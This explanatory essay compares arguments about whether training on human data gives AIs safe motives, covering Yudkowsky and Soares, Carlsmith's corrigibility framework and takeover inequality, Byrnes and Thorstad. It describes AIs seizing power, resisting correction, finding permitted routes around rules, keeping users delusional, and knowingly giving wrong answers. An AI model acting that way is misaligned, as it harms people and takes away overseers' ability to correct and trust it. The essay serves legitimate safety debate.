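Models trained on human text pick up recognizably human traits, though not always good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human data makes an AI likelier to care about human concepts, but they write that "this doesn't help much" in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, from If Anyone Builds It. A model has to learn what words like "kindness" and "friendship" imply to predict text, and they allow that drives loosely related to such concepts might survive even in a superintelligence. But they deny that the AI would then pursue kindness in the sense people mean. As evidence that today's models have strange drives, they mention chatbots that seem to try to keep users with psychosis delusional.

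### Monkeys, typewriters and one act of Hamlet

*If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the reply with a million monkeys at typewriters, who would not produce the collected works of Shakespeare. If we settled for the first act of *Hamlet* and replaced every mistyped word with the nearest real one, their chances would be astronomically better, but they would still fail.

A rough calculation supports this. Shakespeare's works run to about five million characters, and a monkey typing at random with 26 letters and a space bar would produce them about once in 10^(7.2 million) tries. The first act of *Hamlet* has about 40,000 characters, and the monkey would produce it about once in 10^57,000 tries. Sharing the work among a million monkeys would reduce the number of tries each needs by a factor of only 10^6.

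The arithmetic is sound, but the analogy misses the critics' argument that training on human data is more likely to hit the target than a random draw. Settling for one act makes the target larger, but the monkey still types at random. To represent the effect of human data, the analogy would need a typist more likely than the monkey to produce the right text.

| Typist | Average chance of each correct character | Chance of typing the whole act |
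|---|---|---|
| Monkey | 1 in 27 | 1 in 10^57,000 |
| Fluent writer of English who has never read the play | about 1 in 2 | 1 in 10^12,000 |
| Actor who makes one slip per 100 characters | 99% | 1 in 10^175 |
| Actor who makes one slip per 10,000 | 99.99% | 2% |
| Actor who makes one slip per 100,000 | 99.999% | 67% |

The fluent writer is the example that best supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Knowing English improves the writer's odds by 45,000 orders of magnitude, but they remain hopeless. General familiarity with human concepts might likewise leave a model far from the particular arrangement of them that people need. But the actors have also learned from human text, and the best of them usually succeeds. The analogy doesn't show which typist a trained model resembles. Comparing the model to the fluent writer assumes that its improved odds are still astronomically small, which the critics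 dispute.

Correcting typing errors also helps some typists much more than others. It does little for the monkey, because nearly every word is wrong. The actor who slips once per 100 characters makes about 400 slips in the act, and a corrector that repaired 99.9% of them would give a clean copy two times in three. So a larger target helps much more when aim is already fairly good than when it is terrible.

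### Partial values and partial benefits

Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons for thinking that a partly human set of drives would not lead to a partly good future for people. One is that niceness is not a single trait that an AI has more or less of. An AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons, and most of those reasons would not lead it to set aside resources for humans once it could do as it liked.

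They also argue that drives distort one another. They imagine an AI with something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature, which people might take as proof that it was developing humane values. If it became a superintelligence, it might pursue its curiosity without being conscious, and preserve a version of humanity that it had altered to suit its preferences. Humans would also alter nature if they could. Even keen conservationists might eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise animals that larvae are eating alive.

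This is a fair warning about an AI that cares whether humans exist but not what they want. It is weaker for an AI that cares about people's consent, because editing people against their will would violate that preference. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI is unlikely to acquire a concern for consent in the right form.

Their remaining reason concerns the hope that an AI would spare humans a sliver of its resources. Suppose it divides everything between people and paperclips, with a weight of *w* on people, and that its satisfaction with each grows as the logarithm of the resources spent. If *x* is the share that goes to people, the AI maximizes

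w ln(x) + (1 − w) ln(1 − x)

and the best choice is x = w. With a weight of one in a billion, people get a billionth of the resources. In a galaxy of at least 100 billion stars, that is 100 stars or more. If satisfaction grows in direct proportion to resources, however, people get nothing, because every unit counts for more as paperclips.

Yudkowsky and Soares object even to the generous version. The AI would use the share to pursue its own idea of "free people getting what they want", which they say differs from having human values at a low weight. It might separate people so that they couldn't hurt one another, then grant each of them limited wishes that ruined everyone except the most cautious. It might satisfy people's spite as faithfully as their love. It might copy everyone's brain into a simulation and leave them there unsupervised, letting the first people to master the simulation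 become its permanent dictators. They also doubt that an AI would adopt preferences from whatever its training text mentions. That tendency seems to them like a human quirk that may come from peer pressure and tribal ancestry.

The list shows that the phrase has bad readings, but not how probable they are. The claim that "very few" kinds of caring turn out well is based on counting readings, so it needs a measure, just as a count of goals does. Most readers can see that the listed readings are perverse, and a model trained on human writing probably can too. Even if the model understands the sensible reading, its drives may not follow it.

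Yudkowsky doesn't expect such near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current methods are too crude to produce an AI that has nearly all human values but lacks one or two, as in his old example of a mind without a taste for novelty. He expects an AI to get some parts of the goal roughly right in training, but then to prefer something very different when it can choose from a much wider range of outcomes. This argument is about extreme outcomes, so it is much weaker if the AI isn't searching for them.

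Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the supplement that humanity could in principle build an AI that pursued an indirect goal, "the stuff that those creatures are trying to do", without listing every human desire or predicting how morality will change. In the earlier formula, 100 features that each have an even chance of being acceptable give a target of 8 in 10^31. If an AI needed only the right notion of humanity, of what humans are trying to do and of how to pursue it, the same even chances would give a target of one in eight. That is too hopeful, because each notion may involve several others, but the indirect goal still removes the main reason for expecting an astronomically small number. Yudkowsky and Soares then base their pessimism on current training methods and the pressure to hurry.

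### An AI that only has to refuse

Carlsmith replied to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, shortly before he took a job at Anthropic. He finds it plausible that AIs will have strange motives. By "human-like" he means built from human concepts, so an AI that wanted paperclips exactly as people understand them would count, whatever people thought of the goal. He also accepts that an AI that optimized the whole future for a slightly wrong goal would create a nearly worthless world, but he denies that developers need to build such an AI.

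Yudkowsky uses the word *sovereign* for an AI that people could safely let run the future even if it accepted no corrections. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect values, but lets people correct it and doesn't seize power. Carlsmith wants AIs that follow instructions safely, which is close to corrigibility. He points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, since it could do a lot of good with the power.

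In Carlsmith's framework, whether an AI attempts a takeover depends on how satisfied it is with its best obedient option, how averse it is to the methods a takeover requires, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants the power. These can go into one inequality. Let *S* be the value to the AI of its best obedient option, *A* the value of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one, *p* the chance of success and *I* the aversion to the methods. The AI makes an attempt if

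pA + (1 − p)F − I > S

Suppose *S* is 100, *A* is 150 and *F* is 0. With no aversion to the methods, the AI will try to take over if its chance of success is above 67%. With an aversion of 40, it needs a chance above 93%. With an aversion of 60, it never tries, even though the future it would like best might be worthless to humans. Carlsmith thinks the book treats *p* as near 1 and *I* as near zero, so that the slightest ambition is enough to make the AI try.

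Most of the safety in this plan comes from motives that apply to actions instead of outcomes. An AI with a rule against lying refuses to tell a lie now, even if telling the truth will lead it to tell five lies later. An AI could treat instructions the same way. It might work for years to make a company profitable because it was instructed to, without wanting the profit itself, and stop when someone told it to.

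Carlsmith argues that motives like these can be somewhat wrong without being dangerous. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty throughout training. If caring about honesty stops the first AI from seizing power, caring about schmonesty may stop the second, provided that the two concepts still agree in the dangerous situations the AIs actually face. Similarly, two people might disagree about what counts as honest in bizarre hypothetical cases, but this alone would be no reason to expect one to cheat where the other would not.

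Carlsmith's main comparison is with image classifiers, which recognize unfamiliar photographs of cats well enough for practical use but misclassify some altered images that would not deceive a person. Searching for the most catlike image possible is a harder test of the same concept. Carlsmith thinks that an AI refusing to seize power is like a classifier recognizing cats, while an AI running the future is like the search for the most catlike image. He knows of arguments that human value is fragile, but of no comparable argument that a small change in an AI's reasons for obedience would probably make it seize power.

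This is a good reason to think the target is larger for an obedient AI. How much larger depends partly on how hard the AI searches for ways around its own rules. Trying to maximize a goal can lead it to plans that a rule fails to catch, even if nobody is trying to maximize the rule itself. Suppose the AI considers a million plans for making money, of which 1,000 involve seizing power and would earn the most. If a rule independently catches each of those 1,000 plans 99.9% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through, in which case the AI will choose it. To reduce the chance to 0.1%, the rule would have to catch each plan 99.9999% of the time.

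Developers could also reduce the number of dangerous plans available to an AI. With 10 such plans instead of 1,000, the original rule would let one through only about 1% of the time. Carlsmith relies on such limits, and he is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which would have fewer ways to take over. He hopes that AIs about as obedient as current chatbots could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe.

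### Can developers keep an AI correctable?

Carlsmith regards the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI finds a permitted route to a forbidden result, as one of the two biggest obstacles. The other is how much weight the AI should give a rule. The AI will break a rule that has too little weight when the gain is large enough, but too much weight may make it too cautious to be useful. A rule might also stop constraining the AI when the AI replaces the concepts in which it learned the rule, as physicists replaced Newton's concepts with those of quantum mechanics.

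Carlsmith also worries about scheming. Even if an AI isn't scheming, its developers have to move it at some point from situations where it cannot do great harm to situations where it can. He thinks they could raise its abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and test it thoroughly before giving it any. Its abilities and opportunities would then not change at the same time, but its opportunities would still change.

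Carlsmith is somewhat reassured by current models, which behave well in many situations their training did not cover. He says that when they misbehave, it is mostly for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task or playing a character. The attack on real people by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026 seems to fit this description. He asks pessimists who treat the bad cases as evidence to count the good ones too. Even so, he finds the prospect of superintelligences with strange, poorly understood motives extremely scary, and wants research to find another way of building them.

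Yudkowsky and Soares agree that whether an AI accepts correction matters more than whether its values are right. But they think accepting correction requires "a certain sort of injury to its steering abilities", and that the injury would be hard to maintain as the AI became more capable. A system that pursues a goal well gets around obstacles, and people who want to change its goal are an obstacle to its current one. Developers need the system to leave that obstacle alone while staying resourceful about everything else.

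The argument identifies a real conflict but doesn't show how strong it is. People sometimes keep promises they are clever enough to evade, so being able to escape a restraint doesn't always lead to escaping it. But no one has observed an AI that could easily take over and declined. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post on the book's supplement, argues that confidence about something unprecedented can be justified, but grants that readers are right to be wary of such confidence until someone explains it.

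According to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, Harms thinks most proposals fail because they make deference a constraint on some further goal, such as improving the world, which gives the AI a reason to resist human control. To remove this conflict, he proposes training AIs to defer to human control as their only objective, with no moral values at all, by rewarding them for surrendering power or shutting themselves down. This would make the target simpler, but the AI would have no reason of its own to refuse a cruel order.

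### Breeding dogs and evolving humans

The dispute about aim depends partly on which process training resembles. The book most often compares it to natural selection, which shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans use contraception. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the lesson that knowing evolution or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in a different setting.

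*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a post on LessWrong, argues that dogs are a better comparison for trained AIs than humans are. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, as developers choose training text and rewards. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, less of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and most of the breeds that do were bred for aggression.

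According to the post, gradient descent should do better than breeding in two ways. It adjusts every weight after each batch of examples, whereas a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. A dog's genome also contains no concept of what people would want from an ideal companion, but a language model can generate a detailed description of one, so developers can try to connect that concept to the model's behaviour. Developers can also reward any behaviour they like, whereas parents have to raise children whose brains sometimes reward cruelty and cheating.

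The breeding analogy is fairer to developers than the one with natural selection, because nobody was trying to give humans particular values. But breeders also get results they did not select for. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders can see that a pug is gasping, whereas an AI's unwanted trait might stay hidden until the AI had new options. Dogs have never been in a position to overpower their breeders, so the success of breeding is little evidence of what an AI would do in that position. The post itself describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with better owners.

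Breeders also start with a social animal. In an earlier online conversation with Yudkowsky, the writer Scott Alexander asks why an AI punished for stealing would learn "don't get caught" when most children learn "don't steal". Yudkowsky replies that some animals grow thicker fur in the cold only because they have inherited machinery for it, and that the same cold would do nothing for a species without that machinery. He thinks children use similar inherited machinery to turn punishment into morality, and that an AI would not be safe even if several steps of that process happened to go as they do in children.

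Yudkowsky estimates how much information the machinery behind innate human tendencies could contain. The human genome's three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes. If a tenth of that is functional, and a tenth of the functional part wires the brain, evolution had 7.5 megabytes to store every innate tendency. That is little information compared with the trillions of tokens used to train Llama 3.1, but he argues that its content came from a particular history. Human text records what people with this machinery did and said, and a model might learn to predict all of it with different machinery.

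### Would more reinforcement learning make AIs ruthless?

Even if imitation gives an AI decent motives, later training might replace them. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), argues that it will. He mainly studies AI that would learn somewhat like brains do. He begins by asking how any AI that can do impressive things, such as found a company or invent a new science, finds the right actions, since it could hardly succeed by choosing them at random.

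Byrnes sees two workable answers. The AI can copy what a skilled human would do, in which case it will be about as ruthless as the humans it copies. Or it can search for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants, which he calls *consequentialism*. In his view, reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do this by design, and they make an AI ruthless even when its aims are innocent. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and an AI that values human happiness may drug people to make sure they are happy.

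Byrnes credits language models' abilities almost entirely to imitation, and so accepts that the models of early 2026 were not ruthless. But he thinks imitation cannot lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented writing, science and industry without any outside source of training data. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that it would have to depend on which ideas work. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from people would matter less.

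If each round of learning replaced 1% of what a model still retained from pretraining about how to behave, 37% would remain after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000. But if the model used its existing values to decide what to learn, it might preserve them indefinitely, as people often pass on a moral code while replacing most of their technology. Byrnes attributes human decency to social instincts, which each generation inherits anew. An AI would need some equivalent, and he says nobody knows how to provide it.

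Commenters accused Byrnes of skipping the most plausible optimistic view, that reinforcement learning might turn a model trained on human text into a capable planner with human-like goals. One suggested that a model could imitate the whole process by which people make discoveries, including the social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a student before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to a subject absent from their training.

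Byrnes's argument depends less on the limits of language models than it first appears to. Language models increasingly make original discoveries themselves, and his argument then depends on whether the training that makes this possible also makes them ruthless. The experimental evidence so far is mixed. A flawed reward produced broad misbehaviour in one study, while reinforcement learning on a constitution produced only subtle faults in another. Both studies covered far less training than the centuries in Byrnes's box. His claim that reinforcement learning is ruthless by default has good support from older game-playing systems, which started with no knowledge of people, and weaker support from language models, which started with a great deal of it.

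### Slight and catastrophic misalignment

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the inference from "developers will deploy misaligned AIs" to "some of those AIs will try to disempower humanity". On common definitions, an AI that puts slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to take over the world for that reason. The inference therefore needs a much stronger kind of misalignment.

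Thorstad describes two candidates. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an AI cares far too little about disempowering humans. In *rapid swamping*, an AI values something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh human disempowerment. Showing that power would be useful to an AI is not enough to establish either. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

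The distinction is useful, but a preference that seems small can still outweigh everything else. Suppose an AI values each extra cup of green tea at a billionth of the harm of disempowering humanity. If taking over would let it arrange a trillion extra cups, the tea would outweigh the harm a thousand to one. But if the AI valued all the tea in the universe at no more than a thousandth of the harm, no amount of tea would be enough. Whether a small error in an AI's goals is safe therefore depends on the size of the error, whether there is a limit to how much the AI can value what it mistakenly wants, and how much power it could get.

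Thorstad also doubts that training will produce the dangerous kind of error. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that gives every human tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model available, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that errors should become rarer and milder as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and that no known case comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires.

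GPT-4o's answer shows that Russell's story poorly describes how a language model understands instructions, but the answer is much weaker evidence of what a model would do during a long task with real power. Some models that Mishra and colleagues trained on mathematics problems worked out the right answer and then chose option A anyway, so a model that can explain why a habit is mistaken may still have it. Thorstad shows that proponents need an argument for severe misalignment in particular. He gives less reason to be confident that it won't happen, because all the known cases come from systems that had no realistic chance of disempowering humanity.

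### Where the positions differ

Few of these writers say what would change their minds, so the observations in the table are inferences from their arguments. The table also includes Pope and Grace for comparison.

| Position | Size of the target | Where training aims | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Very small, with near misses probably catastrophic | At a tangle of drives loosely tied to human concepts | AIs go on accepting correction as they become more capable, even when they could refuse |
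| Carlsmith | Tiny for a sovereign, much larger for an AI that follows instructions | At motives that may be strange but can still support obedience | AIs that obey equally well in training often seek power in new situations because of small differences in motive |
| Harms, as reported by Wiblin | Simpler if deference is the only goal | At a mixture of intended goals and self-preservation | AIs trained only to defer resist control as often as others |
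| *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* | Small enough to need careful selection, but reachable | Largely where developers direct it, with help from learned human concepts | Well-chosen rewards repeatedly produce harmful traits that appear only when a model gains new options |
| Byrnes | Small for an AI that searches ruthlessly for results | At human-like conduct under imitation, and at ruthlessness under consequentialism | Long reinforcement learning yields original science over many rounds without making models more ruthless |
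| Thorstad | Large enough to include slightly misaligned AIs | At errors that become rarer and milder with broad experience | Capable, broadly trained models knowingly accept grave harm to people for the sake of a goal |
| Pope | Within reach of goals learned from human examples | Near human minds, with the data deciding where | Models trained on human text often pursue goals with no counterpart in that text |
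| Grace | A region wide enough to hold many people's values | Slightly off in many places, with few gross omissions | Small errors in learning often leave out something essential or produce goals that almost nobody could accept |
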